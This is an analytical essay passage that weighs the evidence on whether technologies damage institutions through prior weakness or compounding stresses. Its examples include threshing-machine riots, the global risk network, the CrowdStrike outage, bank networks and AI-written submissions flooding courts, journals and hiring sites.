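In the German case, Nazi broadcasts misinformed their listeners, whereas the Panama Papers exposed an existing fault. But people who already hated Jews may also have learned from the broadcasts that it was now safe to act on their hatred, so the broadcasts may have revealed existing attitudes as well as creating new ones. Whether they revealed hatred or created it matters less here, because a denunciation harms its victim either way.

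### Riots, votes and trust are not collapse

Even where the harm was real, none of the studies shows prior weakness turning an ordinary failure into the collapse of an institution. The British state survived the Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Aidt and Franck that connects the riots to the political reform that followed, so the unrest may have helped repair the state. But an earlier discussion paper with the same title, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas with riots.

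The European election results are even harder to classify. When an incumbent loses votes because of corruption, that is a sign that elections work. The 2-point fall in turnout in an average region is more plausibly institutional harm, but it is small.

Germany is the only one of the three cases in which an institution collapsed. Adena and colleagues can compare thousands of listeners in places with good and bad reception, but they have only one Weimar Republic to study. Their comparison shows where radio moved votes, but not whether the republic would have survived without radio or whether a stronger republic would have withstood the same broadcasts.

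### Conditions chosen after the fact

The prior condition of a parish or a country can be described in many ways, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that seems to matter. Suppose 20 conditions make no difference to the technology's effect, and the researcher tests each separately with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. If the researcher published only that result, it would look like good evidence of amplification.

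The Swing study shows how hard this is for a reader to judge. In the abstract of a January 2017 draft, Caprettini and Voth listed enclosure, the weather and the Poor Law as explanations others had given for the riots, and emphasised threshing machines instead. In the discussion paper's abstract, they wrote that alternative employment reduced rioting but did not mention enclosure. In the abstract of the article published in 2020, they wrote that enclosure "amplified" the effect of the machines.

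This may mean very little, because authors leave many results out of an abstract. Caprettini and Voth also had a good reason to look at enclosure, since the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé had argued in 1969 that it left labourers almost wholly dependent on wages. But a dated plan that named enclosure before Caprettini and Voth had matched machines to riots would have removed the doubt.

Timing matters as well, since a condition that changes after the technology arrives could be one of its effects. The studies vary a good deal in this respect:

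| Condition | When the researchers measured it | When the technology spread |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Up to 1820 | Mostly 1810 to 1830 |
| Historical antisemitism | Before broadcasting began | 1920s and 1930s |
| Overall corruption | Average for 2000 to 2017 | 2008 to 2017 |
| Internet censorship, long-run measure | Average for 2015 to 2017 | 2008 to 2017 |

The measure of antisemitism is the least likely to reflect the technology's own effects, and the measure of internet censorship is the most likely. Guriev and colleagues measured censorship in 2015 to 2017 because countries differed most in those years, but by then most regions and their governments had had years to react to 3G. They also used a measure that changes from year to year, but each year's censorship may be a response to earlier unrest. The overlap in timing is probably less serious for corruption, since countries rarely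 go from very corrupt to very clean within a decade.

A condition can also stand in for something else. Denmark and Switzerland have little corruption, but they also have wealth, reliable newspapers and generous public services. Any of these could explain why 3G raised approval there. The 840,537 interviews don't help much here, because people in one country share its level of corruption. The comparison is therefore between about a hundred countries, and only a few have as little corruption as Denmark.

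Guriev and colleagues mention one other study in which a technology's effect depended on conditions. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found that across Africa from 1998 to 2012, 2G phones made protests easier to organise during economic downturns. A downturn is a passing stress, so this is closer to compounding than to amplification. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. 2G encouraged protest but did not reduce average approval of the government, probably because a small, determined minority can organise a protest without changing what most people think.

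### What result would settle it

The decisive result would be a difference in performance between institutions that researchers had classified as weak or sound before the technology arrived. Suppose they record the vacancies in several hundred courts, and a new filing system then reaches some of the courts early for reasons unrelated to their staffing. In the sound courts, the system adds 8 weeks to the average delay. The result for the weak courts could come out in several ways:

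| Added delay in weak courts | Margin of error on the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 3 weeks either way | Prior weakness made the damage worse |
| 8 weeks | 3 weeks either way | Prior weakness made little or no difference |
| 8 weeks | 15 weeks either way | The study was too small to tell |

The last row matters because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more data than detecting one effect, and a supporter or a critic could easily present an inconclusive study as evidence for their view. For the first row, researchers would also need to compare percentage increases, since adding 20 weeks to a 50-week delay and adding 8 weeks to a 20-week delay are both increases of 40 per cent.

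Court records would largely distinguish delays that had grown from delays that had only become better known, because a delay of 28 weeks is the same length whether or not anybody reads about it. A survey of confidence in the courts would not, since confidence could fall when people learned about delays that already existed. If the records showed no change while confidence fell most in the courts that had always been slow, the technology would have revealed a weakness without making it worse.

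One such study would settle the question only for courts and filing systems. To support a general claim about fragile institutions, the same measure of weakness, chosen in advance, would also have to predict the damage in other kinds of institution and from other technologies. If researchers found only afterwards that vacancies predicted the damage in courts, cash reserves predicted it in newspapers, and old databases predicted it in benefits offices, they still couldn't use the amplification view to predict the damage in the next institution.

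The Swing study could come closest to a proper test with existing records. It already covers thousands of parishes, measures enclosure before the riots, and uses soil as a source of variation in machines that seems largely unrelated to unrest. It still needs a fuller count of the machines, which might let soil predict them well enough in the enclosed and unenclosed halves of the sample separately. If a machine then had the same effect on unrest in both halves, with a narrow margin of error, the case for amplification would lose its best historical example.

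## Whether combined stresses do more harm than their sum

The studies of threshing machines, radio and mobile internet each examined the effects of one technology across places that already differed. Testing whether several stresses on the same institution compound requires a null model, which predicts how much harm they would do together if they did not interact. There is more than one reasonable null model to choose from.

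Suppose one stress alone cuts an institution's performance from 100 to 80, and another alone cuts it from 100 to 70. If the losses are additive, performance under both stresses will be 50. If each stress removes a fixed share of what is left, the losses are multiplicative and performance will be 80 per cent of 70, or 56. If researchers observe 52, the result is evidence against compounding under the additive null model, because it is above 50, but evidence for compounding under the multiplicative one, because it is below 56.

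### Choosing a null model

Knowing whom each stress hurts makes the choice easier. Suppose 100 people are entitled to a benefit, and we measure performance by the number who receive it. Replacing the paper form with a website shuts out 20 of them, and closing the telephone helpline shuts out 30.

| Who loses out | Null model | People who still receive the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Different people each time | Addition | 50 |
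| Two unrelated groups, which overlap by chance | Multiplication | 56 |
| The same people, as far as possible | Dominance (only the larger effect counts) | 70 |

None of these cases involves an interaction. The changes would compound each other only if some people could cope with either one but not with both, such as somebody who could use the website with help over the telephone. Separate counts of the people harmed by each change alone would miss them.

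Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, describe the same assumptions for animals that die under two stresses. They think addition is a poor default because it assumes that the animals most sensitive to one stress are the least sensitive to the other, and they know of no evidence for that. Addition can also give impossible predictions, such as 105 per cent mortality from two stresses that separately kill 55 and 50 per cent of a population.

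When harm is an increase, such as a longer wait, multiplying the effects of two stresses predicts more harm than adding them. In the journal example, one stress raised the wait from 10 weeks to 16 and the other raised it to 19, so addition predicts 25 weeks under both and multiplication predicts 10 × 1.6 × 1.9, or about 30. The example's 40-week wait exceeds both predictions, but a wait of 28 weeks would have been ambiguous because it exceeds only the additive one. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of waiting times because a few waits are extremely long. Dey and Koops warn that this step replaces addition with multiplication, often without the researcher noticing.

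One can also add the stresses themselves instead of the harms, as toxicologists do when they convert a dose of one chemical into the equivalent dose of another. In the benefits office that ran out of slack, two stresses of 15 claims a day make a load of 30. This exceeds the slack of 20, so the backlog grew by 10 claims a day. The harms compounded even though the loads only added up, because either load alone would have fit within the slack. Comparing harms helps predict how bad things will get, while comparing loads helps test whether the stresses change each other.

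The choice of null model can greatly change the predicted harm. Dey and Koops ran five null models on 250,000 simulated combinations of stresses, and the highest and lowest predictions typically differed by 44 percentage points of mortality. No model always predicted the most deaths, so a cautious regulator can't safely default to any one of them. It seems best to choose the null model before seeing the result, and to be confident of compounding only if the harm exceeds what every plausible model predicts.

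### What ecologists have found

Ecologists can test for compounding directly with factorial experiments, often in a laboratory, that compare organisms under one stress, the other, both and neither. They call compounding "synergy" and a combined effect smaller than predicted "antagonism".

Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008), in *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, collected 171 studies of marine and coastal life and compared the results with simple addition. Antagonism was slightly more common than synergy, although the average interaction across all the studies was synergistic. Later work with other null models found different proportions:

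| Work | Null model | As predicted | Synergy | Antagonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crain and colleagues, marine and coastal life | Addition | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| Dey and Koops, survival of animals and plants | Range of five models | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions*, how well ecosystems work | Multiplication | 83% | 3% | 14% |

Much of the difference comes from how strictly each group of researchers defined a match. Dey and Koops re-analysed 121 experiments, most of which earlier reviewers would have compared only with the sum of the separate effects. They counted a result as a match if it fell anywhere between the highest and lowest of the five predictions. That range can be very wide. In their example, stresses that kill 30 and 11 per cent of a population separately could kill from 30 to 78 per cent together. A result inside such a range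 is consistent with no interaction but does little to rule one out.

The freshwater analysis was also lenient, because it counted an effect as a match if it was between half and twice the prediction. An actual loss of 55 per cent would not count as synergy if the null model had predicted 30 per cent. So the 3 per cent figure means very large synergies were rare, but smaller ones could have been common.

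*Quantifying synergistic interactions*, a meta-analysis of experiments with chemicals and parasites, found more synergy where each stress was weak and more antagonism where stresses were strong. This is partly because strong stresses leave little room for extra harm. Two stresses that each kill 80 per cent of a population would together kill 96 per cent if they acted independently, so synergy could add at most 4 percentage points.

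Researchers disagree about what counts as "synergy" when one stress helps and the other hurts. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, object that Crain and colleagues counted such cases as synergistic only if the combined result was worse than the sum. The same problem could easily arise in studies of institutions. If lost trust reduces applications while a new chatbot increases them, researchers should report the actual change in the backlog as well as how they label the interaction.

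### What carries over to institutions

The ecologists' method applies to institutions much better than their percentages do. Courts differ from mussel beds, and ecologists chose which pairs of stresses to study for their own reasons, so we can't infer that 36 per cent of the pairs of stresses on courts will compound. Ecologists can't reliably predict interactions in their own field either. *Rethinking our approach to multiple stressor studies in marine environments* reports that existing experiments reveal few patterns that would help.

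In the marine experiments, pairs of stresses did less harm than the sum of their separate effects about as often as they did more, which weakens the assumption that combined stresses must do more. But pairs may be a poor guide to a general-purpose technology that causes five or six stresses at once. When experimenters added a third stress, the interaction changed significantly in two thirds of cases, and the number of synergies doubled. Crain and colleagues therefore suspect that synergy is common in nature, where more than two stresses almost always occur together.

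Institutions also differ from most laboratory organisms because their managers can move staff and money to the worst problem. In *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009) modelled how a system with limited resources adapts to several harmful factors. If the factors amplify one another, adaptation tends to leave fewer of them important, because the system uses its resources to break up the combination. If only the worst factor matters, adaptation tends to make many factors equally important. A court that moves clerks from filing to listing may therefore stop two stresses from compounding, so whether their combined harm exceeds the sum could depend on whether it is measured in the first month or the third year.

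Simulations are a weaker substitute for experiments. In *A model for integrating the effects of multiple stressors on marine ecosystems*, Bailey and van der Grient (2019) found that their simulated ecosystem's sensitivity to stress depended largely on the strength of the synergies. That is a good reason to measure synergy, but the simulation can't measure it because the modellers chose its strength themselves. A simulated society would have the same limitation.

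### Do global risks set one another off?

Researchers can't run a factorial experiment on the world's governments, so Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, looked for connections between risks in the historical record. They started from a 2013 World Economic Forum report in which more than 1,000 experts had scored 50 global risks, from financial crises to pandemics, by how likely each was to occur within a decade. The experts had also named pairs of risks that influenced each other.

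Szymanski and colleagues then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia for signs that each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012. Fifty risks over 156 months gave them 7,800 data points.

Their model resembles fires in a city, where some houses catch fire on their own and others catch it from a neighbour. Every risk is either active or inactive. For an inactive risk,

chance of becoming active this month = 1 − (1 − p)^(α + βk)

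Here p is the experts' likelihood score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and k is the number of linked risks that were active the month before. The parameter α sets how often risks start on their own, and β sets how much each active linked risk adds. Another parameter sets how long a risk stays active.

*Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) reports fitted monthly values of about 0.0030 for α and 0.0012 for β. With these values, a risk with p = 0.5 has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting in a month when no linked risk is active, and 1 per cent when ten are.

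Szymanski and colleagues tested for contagion by comparing this model with a disconnected version, in which β is zero. They measured fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded history, so values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Version of the model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Connected | −415.6 |
| Disconnected | −420.1 |
| Identical likelihood and influence for every risk | −437.1 |

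The gap of 4.5 between the connected and disconnected versions means the recorded history is about 90 times as probable under the connected one. The connected version has an extra parameter, which always improves the fit a little, but this improvement is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Ignoring the experts' opinions worsens the fit much more, by 21.5 points, so knowing which risks the experts considered likely was more useful than knowing about contagion.

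If the result is right, it counts against treating risks as independent, but it is not evidence of compounding. The model assumes that each active neighbour adds the same β to contagion, however many others are active. If two neighbours each have a 10 per cent chance of setting off a risk alone, together they have a 19 per cent chance, slightly less than the sum. The model can describe cascades, but Szymanski and colleagues would have needed another term for particular pairs of active risks to test for compounding.

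### Why cyber attacks look harmless

Szymanski and colleagues also estimated each risk's contagion potential, the average number of other risks it would set off by itself. Severe income disparity had the highest. Cyber attacks were fairly likely to start on their own but had a low contagion potential, which seems to conflict with the fear that attacks on computer systems will cause many other failures.

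This finding is weak evidence about cyber attacks themselves. In the model, the chance that one risk triggers another depends on the second risk's likelihood score, not on how destructive the first is. A risk therefore has high contagion potential if it stays active for a long time and has many links to likely risks. The experts surveyed for a 2013 report had drawn relatively few links between technological risks and the other categories, so the low score for cyber attacks largely reflects their opinions.

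The ranking of the other risks adds little to the experts' scores either. The four most contagious risks were also the four the experts considered most likely, in the same order.

### Contagion or a common cause?

The links are weakly supported. Szymanski and colleagues connected two risks if at least one expert had named the pair, which produced 515 links out of a possible 1,225. Giving more weight to pairs that more experts had named did not improve the fit, though one might expect it to if the experts had identified real causes. The links could be tested by shuffling them at random many times. If the shuffled networks fitted the history equally well, the improvement from including links would come from risks tending to rise and fall together, and it would matter little which risks were linked.

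The record of events also depends on many judgements. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules used to update the data. American unemployment, for instance, counted as an active risk above 7.5 per cent, and the "War on Terror" was recorded as ending in 2007 because the British government stopped using the phrase. For some risks, a single annual figure set the status for all twelve months, and a long war or recession would produce the same entry for many months. The 7,800 data points therefore provide far fewer than 7,800 independent pieces of evidence.

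Some of the rules could make one event look like two. Niu and colleagues counted the yearly hurricane season as extreme weather, and hurricane damage of more than $1 billion as a failure to adapt to climate change. If the season opens in May and a storm does that much damage in August, one risk becomes active after the other in the record. If the model links the two risks, this sequence could count as contagion.

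A more general problem is that two risks can share a cause that the model leaves out. If a recession, which is not one of the 50 risks, raises unemployment in March and causes a fiscal crisis in June, the model may attribute the crisis to unemployment because unemployment was active first.

Gorban and colleagues reviewed data on people in harsh conditions, polluted trees, poisoned animals and companies in financial crises. When similar individuals came under the same strain, the correlations in the data rose, often before any obvious crisis, and the variation increased too. The theory behind this result assumes that the individuals don't affect one another. So if courts, schools and newspapers start to deteriorate together after a technology arrives, their growing correlation is not evidence that trouble is spreading between them.

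A risk that is active nearly all the time is the hardest to interpret. Severe income disparity was active 90 per cent of the time in the simulations, so it came before almost everything else, and its supposed influence on other risks would be very hard to distinguish from a slightly higher rate of spontaneous starts. Lin and colleagues found a related problem in simulated data, where an overestimate of α could compensate for an underestimate of β. This matters because α in the connected model is only 40 per cent of its value in the disconnected version, which suggests that contagion accounts for roughly 60 per cent of new activations.

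### Has anyone tested the forecasts?

Later work tested the method more than the forecasts. There is only one real history of global risks, so Lin and colleagues used the fitted model to generate 125 artificial ones, estimated the parameters again from each, and compared the estimates with the known values. The errors shrank slowly as the histories grew longer, since halving the typical error takes about four times as much data.

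Niu and colleagues ran a similar test on five yearly versions of the network. After they discarded the one-third of estimates furthest from the known values, the remaining errors were at most 20 per cent for the parameters that govern how risks start. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both tests used data generated by the model, so they can't show whether the real world behaves like the model.

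Niu and colleagues also compared the connected and disconnected versions with the real data for 2000 to 2012. The most extreme month had a probability of 3.4 per cent under the connected version and 0.38 per cent under the disconnected one. They considered 0.38 per cent too unlikely for a record of 156 months, but a record that long would contain about 0.6 such months on average, so seeing one is not very surprising. The model was also fitted to data from these same years.

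A proper test would estimate the parameters from events up to 2012, keep them fixed, and compare both versions' forecasts with later events. Niu and colleagues extended the record to the end of 2016, so they had the data for this test, but they estimated new parameters for each year's network. The Forum's changes to its list of risks also make the test harder. About 20 risks disappeared or merged with others between 2013 and 2017, including severe income disparity, supposedly the most contagious risk.

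Covid-19 offers a rough, informal check. For 2013 to 2017, the model gave the spread of infectious diseases a steady, low level of activity. A pandemic two or three years later does not refute a low probability, but it is not a success for the model either. A more relevant test would compare how well the network and the disconnected version predicted which other risks followed the pandemic.

### The CrowdStrike outage

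The outage of 19 July 2024 is a much clearer case of one technology harming many sectors at once. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to providers of essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, broadcasters went off the air, and some American emergency call centres lost service.

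The hospitals and airlines failed from a common cause, not because one's failure caused the other's. An organisation without the software had no direct problem, even if its neighbours were in chaos. Knock-on effects followed, such as passengers missing connections, but the first wave of failures did not depend on contagion. The outage shows that a technological failure can do enormous damage without setting off a long chain of other crises.

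CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff often had to restart machines that had already crashed one by one and delete a file by hand. Even so, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July. The recovery was fast because the fault was easy to identify and the repair was the same everywhere. A gradual loss of trust or a surge of new cases would have neither advantage.

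Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its system for assigning crews fell behind and was slow to catch up. This might be compounding, if the outage and the backlog of stranded crews made each other worse, or amplification, if Delta's systems were more fragile beforehand. Microsoft blamed outdated technology at Delta, which Delta denied. Neither account is a good measure of Delta's earlier condition, because both companies were arguing after the event with lawyers involved.

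### When connections absorb a shock

Connections between institutions can reduce harm as well as spread it. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) modelled a network of banks that owe money to one another. They proved that in it a dense network is the most stable kind when shocks are small and among the least stable when shocks are large.

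This example simplifies their model. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10. When one bank suffers a bigger loss, it fails and passes the excess to the banks that lent to it. If they fail too, they pass on whatever they can't absorb. Once no bank can absorb any more, the remaining loss falls on depositors.

| Network | Banks that fail after one loss of 65 | Banks that fail after one loss of 120 |
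|---|---|---|
| A ring, in which each bank borrows from one other | 6 | 10 |
| Every bank borrows equally from every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, each fully connected | 5 | 5 |

In the dense network, a loss of 65 leaves an excess of 55 after the first bank fails. The other nine banks share it, and each can absorb its share of about 6. In the ring, the whole 55 hits one bank, which absorbs 10 and passes on 45, and so on until six banks have failed. With a loss of 120, the excess is 110, but the other nine banks can absorb only 90, so every bank in the dense network fails. In the network with two groups, the gap between them keeps the losses from reaching half the banks.

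The turning point in the model is the total slack, which is 100 here. Connections let banks pool their slack, which helps as long as the total is large enough.

Two moderate shocks can therefore compound. Suppose two banks each lose 65 at the same time. In the dense network, either loss alone would cause one bank to fail, but together they exceed the pooled slack, so all ten banks fail instead of two. In the separated network, with one shock in each group, all ten banks also fail, but the shocks don't compound because each would have caused five failures alone.

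Other institutions also pool their slack. A court can borrow judges from the next district, for example, but this stops working if a technology raises demand in every district at once. Cutting the connections between institutions would usually be a poor response, because it would also remove the protection against smaller shocks. Extra slack helps with both smaller and widespread shocks, but it costs money.

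The analogy with banks is limited because banks pass on losses through contracts, in amounts an accountant can calculate, whereas a school has no debt that automatically transfers its failure to a court. Supervisors can also check their assumptions with bank stress tests, which have no equivalent for most public institutions.

### AI in finance

Financial regulators have also thought more carefully than regulators in other fields about AI as a shared source of risk. In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by members of its scientific committee. The report accepts that AI can bring large benefits, but it identifies several features that could worsen existing weaknesses in finance, including dependence on a few suppliers, the use of similar models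 by many firms, the speed of automated decisions, and too much trust in systems that are hard to monitor.

Dependence on a few suppliers is mainly a common cause, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Using similar models could also turn accumulation into compounding. Suppose 100 investment funds each sell their shares once prices have fallen by a set amount. If their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, a 5 per cent fall makes 25 funds sell and a 10 per cent fall makes 50 sell, so two shocks that each lower prices by 5 points cause twice as many sales as one. But if all the funds use the same model, with a limit of 8 per cent, one shock causes no sales and two make all 100 funds sell.

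This leaves out the further fall in prices that the sales would cause, which would make matters worse in both cases. It also assumes that funds using the same AI model would set the same limit. They may not, since two funds can give the same model different instructions and data. The report's case is mostly theoretical, and supervisors would need to find out how similarly firms' systems respond to the same market news. They could do this before any crisis by giving many firms' systems the same invented price falls and counting how many would sell.

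## Whether institutions can adapt in time: the flood of AI-written submissions

AI has made it much easier to write to an institution, and many courts, benefits agencies, journals and employers are already dealing with the results. Most have coped so far, but some only by relying on volunteers or making it harder to apply. The evidence comes from a broad survey of government services, which can't measure how much difference AI made, and from detailed studies of one hiring website and one academic journal.

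### What the effort used to do

Friction limits demand because people tend to apply only if they expect to gain more than the application costs them. Suppose two people are considering a complaint. One has a 10 per cent chance of winning £500 and the other a 90 per cent chance of winning £60, so on average they would gain £50 and £54. If the complaint takes five hours to write and they value their time at £15 an hour, it costs each of them £75 and neither complains. With a chatbot, it takes half an hour and costs £7.50, so both complain, and the complaints body receives one more weak case and one more sound one.

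Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the same reasoning. They accept that individuals rarely calculate like this, but think the model often describes large groups well. Easier access also increased demand before chatbots existed. They cite a Boston app for requesting city services that raised the number of reports by 33 per cent.

Friction also helps institutions sort submissions. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* explains that when an excellent letter took hours to write, only strong candidates who were very interested in the job would put in the time, so employers could learn about both ability and interest from the letter.

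An institution can lose one of these benefits without the other. An employer that caps the number of applications may still lose the ability to tell them apart. A court must deal with every valid claim, however well written, so its main problem is the number and length of the claims.

### Eighty-four government services

Schmitz and colleagues looked for "agentic flooding", which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

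They covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and freedom of information. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Further calls to language models gathered and criticised the evidence on nearly all of these, and a human reviewer decided which to include. Each case had to meet three criteria:

1. There was a specific and plausible way for AI to make the service cheaper to use, such as by drafting a complaint.
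2. Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. A government source or a reputable third party blamed the change on AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, or about 4 per cent of the services on the original list.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Officials blame AI | 58 |
| Only other sources, such as news outlets, blame AI | 26 |
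| Requests became more complex, but not more numerous | 34 |
| Requests became more numerous, but not more complex | 8 |
| Both | 42 |

Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefit. In Britain, people have used it to write small money claims and responses to consultations on local planning. Most users seem to have acted in good faith, though a few cases involve organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

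In 87 per cent of cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. They usually handled the rest of the process themselves, and Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. But agents may already be submitting short forms unnoticed. Officials can often recognise AI-written prose, but a short form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

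### How much of the rise did AI cause?

Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. But they argue that any other explanation would have to account for many independent mistakes by officials in different countries.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a case could enter the dataset only if somebody had blamed AI. If a thousand services had growing caseloads for reasons unrelated to AI, and officials at one in twenty wrongly blamed AI, the same search could turn up 50 cases. The mistakes also wouldn't be independent, since officials read similar news and AI is a convenient excuse for a backlog.

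Annual figures would help, but only 25 of the 84 cases have them. Schmitz and colleagues chart 12 of these, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't be their only cause. Suppose a tribunal's caseload grew by 10 per cent a year and reached 1,331 in 2022. The same trend would take it to about 1,772 by 2025. If the tribunal received 2,000 cases that year, that would be 669 more than in 2022 but only about 228 above the trend, and even those might be due to a change in the law.

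The dataset probably also omits many services where AI increased demand but nobody said so publicly. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini ask for help in dealing with government, although nobody knows how many of those conversations lead to a submission. AI seems very likely to have added to the work of many of the 84 services, but the amount is unknown.

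### Cover letters as a signal

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured the loss of sorting directly, using 5.8 million bids for more than 114,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where people compete for short-term work. Each bid includes a price and a cover letter. In April 2023, the site introduced a button that wrote the letter automatically. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had.

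Cui and colleagues scored each letter by how closely its words matched the job description, giving more weight to unusual words. Before the button was introduced, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 17 per cent more likely to win the job.

Using the button made letters much more tailored, by about 1.3 standard deviations. The workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most from having access to it, so letters became more alike. A tailored letter then told an employer less about its writer, and the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) fell by 52 per cent:

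| Letters | Change in the link between tailoring and callbacks |
|---|---|
| Written with the button | −70% |
| Written without it | −36% |

The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Cui and colleagues report that *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found a similar decline on the same site with a different measure of tailoring.

The fall for letters written without the button suggests that employers discounted all letters because they couldn't reliably tell which were AI-written. Workers who still spent an hour on a letter got less in return. But some of the letters in the second row may have been written with ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the button appeared.

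Employers adapted within the first month. They relied more on applicants' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past reviews, and the link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22 per cent. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary.

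If hiring stays the same overall, the harm probably falls on newcomers, who have no reviews and could once make up for that with a good letter. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure it.

Freelancer.com was also in an unusually good position to adapt. Employers could ignore the letters and look at reputation scores, which the site already displayed. The site also limited monthly bids, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the button, so there was a limit to how many more applications people could send when writing them became easier. Most courts have neither reputation scores for claimants nor monthly limits on claims.

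### A journal that doubled its editors

The journal *Organization Science* received more submissions, and less informative ones. For its editorial *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the journal's AI task force analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to early 2026. It used detection software to estimate how much of each abstract was AI-written, and checked on a sample of 230 manuscripts that abstracts were a reasonable guide to the full text.

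Submissions were 42 per cent higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes a full year in which authors could use ChatGPT, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Submissions had also been growing for years.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to AI because manuscripts with little or no AI writing became fewer while the others multiplied, but this could also happen if AI caused none of the growth. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 manuscripts a year, all written without AI, and now receives 142 because the field has grown. If 60 per cent of authors now use AI to polish their prose, the journal gets about 85 manuscripts with AI writing and 57 without.

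Their figures on what happened to the manuscripts are more informative:

| Estimated AI writing in the abstract | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

The most heavily AI-written manuscripts were 10 per cent of submissions but only 6 per cent of those that went to reviewers, because editors rejected most of them before review. Their higher rejection rate may arise because authors whose papers tend to be rejected also use AI more, not because AI made the papers worse. In a comparison of manuscripts by the same author, the amount of AI writing no longer predicted the editors' decision.

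The journal coped by recruiting, growing from 6 deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all of them volunteers. This kept each deputy's workload about the same and sometimes reduced that of senior editors, but some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the articles the journal publishes still show little sign of AI writing.

Reviewers now use AI too, in over 30 per cent of recent reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, and they scored much worse on readability. They didn't make rejection more likely. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring these reviews and using their own judgement, which takes more of the editors' time.

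### Pressure to publish

Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether submissions rose more where the pressure to publish was already strong. In 2005, a widely used ranking of business schools began to count the schools' articles in a list of leading journals that includes *Organization Science*. They compared 48 schools that published much more in those journals afterwards with 48 that responded less but had a similar record before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions rose by about 1.2 more manuscripts per school in the first group than in the second, and manuscripts with signs of AI writing accounted for all of the difference.

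This looks like amplification, and the reasoning isn't circular, because Gartenberg and colleagues classified the schools using data up to 2020. The case is also a variation on the view, because the weakness was in how universities reward their staff but the extra work fell on a journal.

The evidence has two problems, however. Without the schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the estimate falls by a third and is much less certain. The responsive schools are also defined as those whose publications grew most by 2020, so they were probably already submitting more before ChatGPT. If so, the same percentage rise everywhere would have added more manuscripts at those schools.

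### Fifty lost frictions

The same thing may be happening in many other places. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 kinds of submission that AI has made cheaper, including letters to politicians, patent applications, insurance claims, scholarship essays and comments at planning meetings. He updated the evidence to August 2026 and rated each item:

| Rating | Meaning |
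|---|---|
| Three stars | A named institution and a checkable number, from a source close to the original |
| Two stars | Solid support that the pattern is not a one-off |
| One star | Real evidence, but thin, dated, second-hand or from an interested party |

Narayanan adds a warning sign to claims that are unverified, contested, or made by an interested party. The cover-letter study gets three stars and the Wharton article gets two. A blog post that predicts the "practical extinction" of cold emails by 2027 gets one star and a warning sign. He complains that serious writers often repeat its prediction.

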